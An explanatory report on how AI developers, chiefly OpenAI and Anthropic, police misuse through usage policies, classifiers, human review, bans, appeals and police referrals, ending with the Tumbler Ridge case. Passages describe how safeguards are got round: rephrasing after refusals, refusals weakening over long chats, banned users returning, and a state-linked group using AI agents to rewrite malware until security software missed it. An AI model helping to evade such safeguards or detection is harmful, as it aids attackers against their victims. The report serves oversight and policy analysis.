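# Competition between AI developers over commitments to prevent misuse and act on dangerous accounts

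## What AI developers promise about misuse, and where they promise it

Frontier developers are companies that train and offer the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They sell similar products to overlapping customers, and each has told the public that it will try to stop people from using these products to do harm. Such harm is usually called misuse. For example, a person might have a model write a convincing fake email from a bank to steal passwords. Harm that a model causes unprompted, such as deleting a customer's files while tidying a folder, is a separate problem with its own remedies.

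Safeguards are measures that block or limit misuse. Developers build some into the model by training it to refuse certain requests, and others operate outside the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes an automated program that detects when a user may be trying to get spam or malware out of Claude, the company's chatbot. The system can then add instructions, unseen by the user, that steer Claude's answer away from the harmful content.

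Developers explain what their safeguards are for in two kinds of published document. A usage policy lists what users may not do, such as use the chatbot to harass a former partner, and the developer enforces it with warnings, suspensions and bans. A safety framework sets out which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of dangerous capability. For example, a developer might commit to adding stronger filters before it releases any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

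The remaining terms describe what happens to a user, and a Canadian case illustrates them. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, or marked it for closer review. Human reviewers found a breach of the usage policy, and the company closed the account, which is called an account ban. The reviewers also considered a police referral, which is a report about a user that a developer makes to law enforcement on its own initiative. OpenAI made no referral that month, and the account turned out to belong to the person behind the attack at Tumbler Ridge. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described these events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026.

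### Everyday harm and catastrophic harm

AI developers make promises about two kinds of misuse. The first is everyday harm by individuals through violence, fraud, stalking or child sexual abuse material. The second is catastrophic harm, meaning biological and chemical weapons and serious cyberattacks.

The evidence for the two families is of different kinds. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images as well documented, though nobody has good data on how common they are. For biological weapons, it cites test results. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such weapons.

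To keep a promise about everyday harm, a company has to start by monitoring what its customers do. A promise about catastrophic harm depends on what the model can do, so the work starts in the lab, before any customer uses it. Cyberattacks fall into both categories. One user's attempt at ransomware is a crime much like fraud, while a model that can break into a power grid unaided is a matter for national security agencies.

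### The documents

Usage policies contain both families, usually without ranking them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, lists terrorism and weapons development alongside real money gambling and unsolicited safety testing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from making a pathogen more transmissible, selling fake IDs, and tracking a person's location without consent. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) makes the policy part of the company's contract with each individual user. That contract mostly binds the user. It includes pages of prohibitions but only a few lines on what the company undertakes to do when someone breaks them, and the people a user might harm are not parties to it.

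Both companies can make exceptions. OpenAI may exempt specific partners from certain restrictions case by case. Anthropic may write different restrictions into contracts with some government customers if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate.

Privacy policies and data terms cover how much of a conversation the company keeps, for how long, and who may read it, which usage policies mention only briefly. These are promises too, and they can make promises about misuse harder to keep, since a developer cannot find a pattern in records it has deleted. Anthropic has a 30-day retention rule for its most capable models and applies its terms for those models wherever customers use them, including through other companies' clouds.

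Safety frameworks cover only catastrophic misuse and dangers from the models themselves. Anthropic has two. According to its Transparency Hub, its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy California's SB 53 and other legal requirements, adds cyber offence, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to match the California law and the European Union's code of practice. Neither company lists stalking or fraud as a risk area in these documents.

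Letters to governments are narrower and tend to follow a failure. O'Leary's letter lists what OpenAI "will" do: set up a direct contact for Canadian police, strengthen its criteria for referrals, point distressed users to local help, and get better at catching banned users who return. OpenAI already had a system for catching returning users when it made that last promise, but it had found the Tumbler Ridge perpetrator's second account only after the perpetrator's name became public. Joint pledges by several developers are the broadest of these documents and give the least detail about what happens to any one user.

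### The parts of a promise

A promise can be divided into five parts: what triggers it, what the company will do, who decides, who can check, and how the company may change it. The same promise can be firm in one part and nearly empty in another. One example is OpenAI's promise, in its 28 April statement *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), to tell the police about certain conversations. Another is the enforcement sentence near the top of Anthropic's usage policy.

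| Part | OpenAI on police referrals | Anthropic on account action |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Conversations that "indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Suspicion that a user "may have violated" the policy |
| Action | Notify law enforcement | Anthropic "may" warn the user, or throttle, limit, suspend or end access |
| Who decides | OpenAI's trained reviewers, with outside expertise in difficult cases | Anthropic's Safeguards Team |
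| Who can check | OpenAI names no outside body | Anthropic names no outside body |
| How it may change | OpenAI adjusts its criteria in response to usage, new risks and expert advice | Anthropic updates the policy as technology and risks change |

OpenAI sets a high bar for notifying the police, but it commits to doing so once a risk is imminent and credible. Anthropic sets a very low bar and makes action entirely optional. It can act on a suspicion, and it can also do nothing about a proven violation without breaking its word. The policies differ partly because they cover different actions. A company can reopen an account that it closed by mistake, but it cannot undo a police visit, so it makes sense to require more evidence for a referral than for a warning.

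The firmness of OpenAI's sentence depends on how the company applies "imminent and credible" in practice. In the Canadian case, O'Leary wrote that in June 2025 the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in the account. OpenAI then loosened its criteria, which no longer require a user to mention a target, a means and a time, and O'Leary told the minister that the company would refer the same account under the new protocol. Nearly the same wording would now lead to a different decision on the same facts because the internal criteria changed, and the April statement only sketches those criteria. Comparing two developers by their published wording can therefore miss differences in when they would refer an account.

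Anthropic has also changed when it may act against a user. In the June 2024 version of its *Usage Policy*, the relevant sentence began "If we learn that you have violated our Usage Policy", which suggests that the company would know about a violation before acting. Now a suspicion is enough. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, a version that takes effect on 12 November 2026 also adds warnings to the list of possible responses. The newer wording lets Anthropic step in earlier and more gently, but it gives harmless users less protection against being wrongly treated as dangerous, and it adds no duty to act.

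Both companies make firmer promises about child sexual abuse, which shows that promises about individual users don't have to be vague. US law already requires online services to report what they find on this subject. Anthropic says it "will report" such material to the authorities, along with cases where a minor may be at imminent risk. OpenAI reports apparent abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for these reports.

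Both sample sentences are weakest on who can check whether the promise is kept. OpenAI lets people appeal against a ban, which helps protect users from mistaken bans. Nobody can appeal against its decision not to make a referral, because the person at risk doesn't know about the decision. In the February letter, OpenAI committed to transparency about its reports to law enforcement but didn't say what it would publish or when. Promises about catastrophic harm are easier to check. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months and submits them to independent outside reviewers.

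### From the White House to the current frameworks

Usage rules are older than any joint pledge. OpenAI's changelog goes back to February 2021, when the company did not allow customers to build tools that write tweets or Instagram posts. It then reviewed applications before they went live. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and on 9 November it dropped registration altogether and turned to automated and manual monitoring instead. It released ChatGPT three weeks later. The present arrangement, in which almost anyone can sign up and the company looks for misuse afterwards, dates from those changes.

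The first large joint pledge came in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) bound Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information on managing risks, including attempts to get around safeguards. The summary by a law firm, WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), shows that misuse was an explicit subject of the testing, alongside biological and cyber risks. Fraud came in sideways, through a commitment to help users recognise AI-generated content. The companies said nothing about closing accounts or calling the police. (Outside researchers later scored them on the 2023 list.)

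Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The UK government encouraged other developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations, including xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, went further. According to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the following summit, in France. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

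The Seoul pledge commits companies to a dramatic action, but the trigger is soft because each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and others. Signatories may change their approach, but they have to say so publicly and give reasons. Neither of the two sample sentences above on individual users comes with a comparable duty.

Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. When they wrote, most such measures were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of them into law. Anthropic's December 2025 compliance framework and OpenAI's May 2026 compliance framework are part of that shift toward legal requirements. Anthropic also revised its voluntary policy in February 2026, and a new White House accord followed in September.

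Over three years, promises about catastrophic harm moved from a White House announcement into published frameworks, and then partly into documents governed by a statute. Promises about everyday harm mostly stayed in each company's own rules. We can infer from the documents, though the companies do not say so, that a developer can differ from its rivals on when it calls the police without outsiders noticing, while a missing safety framework is easy to see.

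### What developers compete for

Developers want individual users for more than their subscriptions. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that when Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it called individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people try Claude at home and then push for it at work. On that logic, a developer can lose an office full of customers if it wrongly bans a user or if users suspect that strangers read their chats. But a promise to review chats can attract other people. OpenAI's parental controls, under which it may alert a parent when reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats, presumably make ChatGPT easier to accept in some homes.

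Business customers have more leverage, and the business risk of a promise is well documented in their case. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and responses from its most powerful models for 30 days. Many large customers were used to zero data retention, in which the developer discards the text once it has processed it. Anthropic argued that the most sophisticated misuse spreads over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then deletes it will miss the pattern. It also predicted that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

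OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in requiring data logs. In August it previewed a system that would look for warning signs across several interactions while offering zero retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). For example, a user might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about what security tools can detect in a later one.

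Two weeks later Anthropic announced in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that businesses could keep the 30 days of records in their own cloud storage. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers would get zero retention on two of Anthropic's top models, which suspended for them the safeguard that Anthropic had called necessary.

Competition from OpenAI explains only part of this. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that banks and other regulated firms accepted the security argument but still could not use the models, because letting another company hold their data meant notifying clients and rewriting contracts. Those obligations would have existed without any rival, but OpenAI's different offer gave Anthropic more to lose by waiting, as the company had foreseen.

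The compromise also changed the promise by letting the customer, instead of Anthropic, decide how to respond to a suspected attack. Metz reported for Bloomberg in November, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that software still scans the records for signs of an attack, but the customer receives the details and Anthropic gets an alert without access to the data behind it. This may work as well or better for a bank with its own security staff, but it works less well if the customer is the one misusing the model.

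Third, developers compete on speed of release. This mostly affects their promises about catastrophic misuse, since tests and new safeguards take time before a launch. Anthropic told investors that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the same filing, the company warned that it might discover a dangerous capability only after release, and then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense.

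A developer with a reputation for preventing misuse can hope to win cautious customers and friendlier regulators, but a competitor's failure could still hurt it. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a related warning that other companies may not adopt similar safety measures. A developer that spends heavily on safeguards therefore keeps only part of the benefit.

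## How dangerous use is detected and accounts are closed

To enforce a usage policy, a developer has to find a few dangerous conversations among a very large number of ordinary ones. OpenAI and Anthropic do this in roughly the same order. The model answers or refuses, automated systems screen the exchange, employees review some of what the systems flag, and the company decides whether to act against the account. Anthropic described its process in August 2025 and OpenAI in April 2026, but neither gave error rates. Both were writing for a general audience, eight months apart, so a step that only one of them mentions may well exist at both.

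### Refusal by the model

OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but wants them to answer neutral questions about violence. For example, a student who asks how a terrorist group bombed a railway should get the history without details that would help someone repeat the attack. Anthropic tests each new model before release on clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Anthropic's models grade the answers, and people check the grading.

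OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that refusals become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, according to El Observador's *OpenAI admite que revisa conversaciones en ChatGPT*. After many exchanges, the model could give an answer that its training should have prevented. In its April 2026 statement, OpenAI said that it had improved how ChatGPT recognises warning signs across long conversations, but it gave no measurements.

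A refusal also doesn't stop the person who made the request from rephrasing it, opening a new chat or trying another company's model. The developer learns that someone is trying to do harm only if a separate system monitors use.

### Automated screening

A classifier is a program that scores text for signs of a given kind of harm. If the score passes a threshold, the system flags the conversation or intervenes immediately. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude, either by giving the model special instructions or by training a separate version. It can run several at once, each for a different kind of harm.

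OpenAI uses classifiers too, along with reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists. A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before it answers, so it can compare a conversation with a written rule. OpenAI gives away a safety model of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides written policies that other developers can paste into the model and edit to change what it looks for. A reasoning model takes more computing power than a small classifier, so it would make sense to save it for doubtful cases, though OpenAI does not explain how it divides the work.

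Hash matching computes a short fingerprint of each uploaded image and compares it with a database of fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material. This method rarely makes mistakes, but it cannot recognise images that are not yet in the database. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for new images produced 2,018. A year earlier, when Anthropic described only hash matching, it had reported 613 pieces of content.

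A blocklist is a list of known bad items, such as web addresses. OpenAI does not publish what is on its lists. Anthropic and its outside web search provider block addresses with illegal content, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Anthropic also takes reports from users, which can reveal harm not visible in the chat, such as a message someone wrote with Claude and sent to a victim.

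The two companies' accounts differ most on what happens right after screening flags possible misuse. Anthropic puts more emphasis on intervening during the conversation. It can steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop Claude from responding. It also built an option to turn off the feature that lets Claude operate a computer when an account shows signs of misuse. OpenAI's April statement presents screening mainly as a way to decide which accounts its reviewers should look at.

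Both companies also look for patterns across messages. Anthropic summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together. For example, an account that asks for 400 angry social media posts about an election, each in a different voice, is probably running an influence operation, even though a request for any one of those posts would be ordinary.

All of these systems make mistakes in both directions. El Observador reports that in August 2025 OpenAI said its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and so failed to block content they should have blocked. In October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media also found that the teen version of ChatGPT often warned parents too late, or not at all, about chats on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI va limita accesul adolescenților la informații despre arme pe ChatGPT*. These harms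 are different from misuse, but the finding suggests that missed cases are common in at least one area where OpenAI has promised to act.

### Human review

When OpenAI's systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff review the exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant behaviour over time. They can find a violation, pass the case on for closer investigation, or dismiss it as low risk. OpenAI limits what reviewers can access and binds them to confidentiality. Anthropic says only that it uses "a combination of automated systems and human review", which does not commit it to having a person read every flagged conversation.

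Context helps a reviewer judge jokes, fiction and homework, but it helps less when the same request fits both a good and a bad purpose. In 2026 Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application to study chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The research aimed to alter how the virus spreads and evades the immune system. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports the company's view that such work could "certainly" lead to better vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous.

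The applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm, and its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said the company did not know whether anyone intended to make a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). A reviewer could read every message in such an account and still not know what the user intended, so the company has to decide whether it would rather risk closing a harmless account or leaving a dangerous one open.

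### Why most flags for violence are wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false positives when the behaviour it looks for is very rare. A false positive is a harmless conversation or user that it flags as dangerous. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning violence. If the classifier catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it flags 90 people planning violence and about 100,000 harmless people. Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

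Suppose human reviewers then check all of these flags and uphold them for 90% of the flagged planners and 5% of the flagged harmless users. That leaves 81 planners and 5,000 harmless people. Although the reviewers cleared 95,000 harmless people, only about one in 63 of the remaining users is dangerous. The company has also missed 19 planners, ten because the classifier never flagged them and nine because reviewers dismissed the flags.

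The company can move either threshold. The table below shows what might happen, again with invented numbers.

| Setting | Planners flagged | Harmless users flagged | Planners left after review | Harmless users left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 100,000 | 81 | 5,000 |
| More sensitive classifier (catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.5%) | 95 | 500,000 | about 86 | 25,000 |
| Less sensitive classifier (catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 70 | 10,000 | 63 | 500 |
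| Reviewers demand more evidence (pass 60% of planners, 0.5% of others) | 90 | 100,000 | 54 | 500 |
| Reviewers demand less evidence (pass 98% of planners, 15% of others) | 90 | 100,000 | about 88 | 15,000 |

With the more sensitive classifier, the company has to review 400,000 more flags to find about five more planners. If each review takes five minutes, total review time rises from about 8,300 hours to about 42,000. Letting reviewers close accounts on less evidence adds no staff time, but 10,000 more harmless people may lose their accounts. Using a less sensitive classifier and requiring more evidence save money and reduce complaints, but leave more planners undetected.

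A company notices quickly when it flags too much, because it pays the reviewers and hears from angry customers. When it flags too little, the harm falls on a victim who may never learn that a chatbot was involved. A company that responded only to the problems it could see would therefore tend to set its flagging thresholds too high, even if it had no competitors.

Flags are much more likely to be correct when the misuse is common. If one million of the 100 million users were sending spam, the same classifier would flag 900,000 spammers and 99,000 harmless users, so about 90% of its flags would be correct. A developer can reasonably let software ban spammers without human review of each case, but it would be reckless to do the same with people flagged for planning a murder.

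Real systems can also do better than this example, because a pattern across several conversations is stronger evidence than one message, and a report from a victim is stronger still. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many dangerous users its classifiers miss or what share of its flags are false, so outsiders can't tell where they have set their thresholds.

### Bans and users who come back

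When OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic also has defences against fraudulent sign-ups. Anthropic says people whose personal Claude accounts it bans can still log in to export their data. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* reports that since July 2026 OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts when it bans their teenager over violence.

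Companies find linked accounts by comparing the technical traces they leave. In February 2026 Anthropic announced it had identified about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three Chinese developers were using to copy Claude's abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports that Anthropic traced them through internet addresses, shared infrastructure and data attached to each request.

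An operation of that size leaves much more evidence than one person with a second account, which may help explain why OpenAI was slow to find the Tumbler Ridge perpetrator's second account. Looser matching would catch more returning users, but also people who merely share a home, school or office with a banned user.

Wrongful bans do more damage now that people rely on these products for work. In April 2026, Anthropic's automated safeguards mistakenly suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) reports that employees lost access to workflows and data without warning or a clear explanation. OpenAI had a "mass suspension event" on 5 July. According to a reply in the thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support* on OpenAI's user forum, the affected accounts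 had been restored, but the case of a user who was still locked out probably needed individual review.

### Appeals and the jump in Anthropic's bans

Like OpenAI, Anthropic lets banned users appeal. The user logs in with the banned account and fills out a form, which the Safeguards team can then investigate. Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it bans, how many people appeal, and how often it reverses a ban. The figures below come from the reports it has issued since early 2025, and the last column is calculated from them.

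| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next. The total includes bans for breaking its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which restricts the countries where people may use Claude, as well as its usage policy, so the increase doesn't show how many more dangerous users Anthropic found. For example, a student in Russia who uses Claude for chemistry homework can appear in the same total as someone who uses it to commit fraud.

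A change in definition probably doesn't explain the jump in the first half of 2026. In its report on the first half of 2025, Anthropic mentioned only violations of the usage policy. In the next report, it added the terms of service and the region policy. If the new wording reflected a change in counting, it may have inflated the total for late 2025, but Anthropic used the same wording for the first half of 2026.

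Anthropic gave no reason for the rise when it published the figures, and did not break down the bans by cause. The closest thing to an explanation is in the documents it filed to sell shares. According to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026), which relies on a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, these documents show that users who broke Anthropic's access rules brought in between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion from January to September 2026, or 5 to 7% of its revenue. These users resold access without permission or used Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

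So access violations were happening on a huge scale in the same months as the bans. But Anthropic tightened its checks in August and September, and Russian users reported mass bans in October, both too late to explain a total that ends in June. Growth in the number of users, bulk sign-ups by resellers and more aggressive detection could all have contributed, but the published figures don't show how much each did.

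Anthropic earns money from users who misuse its models until it finds them, and it explains the delay by saying that detection takes time. When it bans them, it loses paying customers. Slow detection would therefore be profitable in the short run, but that alone doesn't show that the company was slow on purpose.

Serious misuse is probably behind only a small share of bans. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Even the 24,000 accounts it linked to Chinese developers would be about 0.2% of its bans in the first half of 2026.

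The rise in successful appeals is harder to dismiss, because overturned bans grew about 25-fold while bans grew eightfold. This could mean that Anthropic became more careless, that it made one large mistake and then corrected it, or that it became more generous with appeals. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed, so the 11% success rate of appeals can't be taken as the share of all bans that were wrong. A spammer with hundreds of disposable accounts has no reason to appeal, and some innocent people give up or never find the form. Anthropic overturned about 0.4% of all bans, which is best read as a minimum for its error rate.

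People probably didn't make most of these decisions, either. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day. At five minutes per account, checking each one would have taken more than 900 people working full-time for six months. Banning accounts without human review may be fine for fake sign-ups, but it makes the appeal more important, because that could be the first time a person looks at the case.

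Users complain that the appeals process gives them too little information to contest a decision. *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (ASI 启示录, 2026) describes a developer whose paid plan Anthropic shut off on 3 October. Anthropic rejected the appeal by citing a violation of the usage policy, without naming the rule. This is only the developer's account. A company has a reason to be vague, since a detailed explanation would teach a real offender what to avoid next time, but an innocent user cannot answer an accusation without knowing what it is.

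### The account that OpenAI restored

A company can also wrongly grant a user's appeal. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint that the law firm Edelson PC filed in San Francisco on 9 April, alleges that OpenAI banned a dangerous man and then restored his account. The plaintiff is his former girlfriend. Her lawyers did not have his chat logs when they filed, so they relied on emails he had copied to her, material he had made with ChatGPT and sent to her, and his behaviour.

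According to the complaint, OpenAI told the man on 28 August 2025 that it was closing his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day, saying that it had reviewed the account carefully and would consider no more requests. The next day it emailed him to apologise for closing the account by mistake, and restored his access. The lawyers quote these emails directly, so this sequence is the best-supported part of their case.

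The man then wrote to OpenAI several times to get his paid subscription back. He included a link to a report, written by ChatGPT, that gave Doe's full name and scored her character. In another email he said it was a matter of "life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers. OpenAI's staff treated the exchange as a login problem.

On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI herself. She identified the man as her stalker, explained that he was sending reports ChatGPT had written about her to her family and colleagues, and asked OpenAI to ban him permanently. OpenAI replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that it was reviewing the information. She says she heard nothing more. Over the next two months the man threatened her repeatedly. In January 2026 police arrested him, and prosecutors brought four felony counts for bomb threats and assault with a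 deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial. In April it ordered his release because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time.

The complaint is weaker on what OpenAI knew when it restored the account. Edelson PC claims that a human reviewer restored it even though it contained chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Those titles come from a screenshot that the man sent Doe around 25 September, almost four weeks after the restoration, and the lawyers have not shown that the chats existed in August.

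The original flag may also have been wrong even though the man was dangerous. The files he listed for OpenAI were mostly about breathing, smoking bans and sleep apnea, and some described unborn babies suffocating by the hundreds of millions. Text like that might set off a weapons classifier by accident. A reviewer who checked only whether he was building a weapon could have correctly concluded that he wasn't and restored his account, even though he was using it to harass a woman, which OpenAI's rules also prohibited. A reviewer would have had to look at the whole account to notice the harassment, which OpenAI says its reviewers now do.

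OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with its November reply to Doe, unless OpenAI meant the man's release. On 13 April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers. The logs should show whether the account contained anything in August that a careful reviewer would have caught.

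### Ending a chat before closing an account

For years, the main choice after a violation was between doing very little and closing the account. OpenAI has begun to add steps in between. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports a plan the company announced on 30 October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when it shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously hurting another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. The company said it would begin introducing these safeguards within weeks.

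Because so many flags are false, it makes sense to end a conversation before resorting to a ban. In the invented example, 5,000 harmless people remained after human review. A ban would take away their chat history and perhaps their work, while a novelist whose violent plot got a chat ended could start a new one with little more than annoyance. The company can therefore act sooner and on weaker evidence. But a dangerous user whose chat is ended also learns that the system has detected something, and may move to another service where nobody has seen the earlier conversations.

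OpenAI introduced a similar measure for child sexual abuse material in November. ChatGPT stops the conversation, shows a warning and hides the chat from the user's history, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. OpenAI may also suspend the account temporarily, and can close it permanently for repeated violations after a separate review. Users can appeal, but the account stays suspended during the appeal.

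The November measure covers personal accounts on the web and on phones. It does not yet apply to business, enterprise, education or healthcare workspaces, to voice conversations, or to OpenAI's coding tool and desktop apps. The same request can therefore lead to a suspension on a personal account but not on an employer's, though there may be technical or contractual reasons for the difference.

Under the October plan, ChatGPT will also give all users, whatever their age or reason for asking, less detail about past mass attacks, including how the attackers got their weapons. Because this restriction doesn't depend on identifying dangerous users, it avoids wrongly flagging people, but historians and journalists will get less help too.

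### What threat intelligence reports add

Routine screening checks all users for known kinds of harm, while threat intelligence teams investigate particular groups, such as state hackers, fraud rings and propaganda operations. Anthropic says that its team looks for unusual activity, compares it with outside information about known attackers, and watches the forums where they meet. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish some of what they find. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported since February 2024.

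Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that it calls GTG-20006 and links to Russian espionage. The group used AI to write and run much of its operation against Ukrainian and European governments, diplomats and drone makers. When security software detected one of its malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the program until the software no longer recognised it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and took hundreds of gigabytes of data. It copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a technology authority in North Africa.

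The case shows that a handful of accounts can do more damage than millions of fake sign-ups, which a count of bans can't show. Anthropic's safeguards did not stop the group before the thefts happened. Anthropic says that after each case it strengthened its safeguards and, where appropriate, gave information to the authorities and other companies. As an example of stronger safeguards, Anthropic reports in the separate study of 832 banned accounts that it updated Claude's classifiers to detect the highest-risk users.

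These reports are a poor guide to how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Each company also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam run from Cambodia that was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. That estimate rests mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify it.

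Closing an account can fail to stop a system the user has already built. One Claude subscriber, whom Anthropic believes to be a consultant working with Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million phone SIM cards. The Next Web reports that the finished system used other AI models running on local machines, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account.

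OpenAI had a similar experience with a user connected to Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. OpenAI banned the account. The user's reports described a larger effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which also used AI models, most of them Chinese, running on its own computers.

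## When a developer reports a user to the police

An account ban keeps a person off one company's product, at least under one login, but it doesn't address what the person intends to do next. For that, a developer has to tell someone else, usually the police. The level of apparent danger at which a developer does so is its referral threshold. OpenAI's threshold was high in June 2025, when it banned a user in Canada but did not tell the police. The user went on to kill eight people, and OpenAI's decision has shaped most of the debate since.

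### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

A ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios involving gun violence over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's detection systems flagged the account for the "furtherance of violent activities", according to Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities*, which relays the Associated Press. About a dozen employees then discussed the messages. Some saw signs of real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided against it, and the company banned the account. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes this account of the debate to The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story.

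OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged the account, banned it and considered a referral. British Columbia also alleges in a lawsuit that the company's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has yet tested any claim about who overruled whom.

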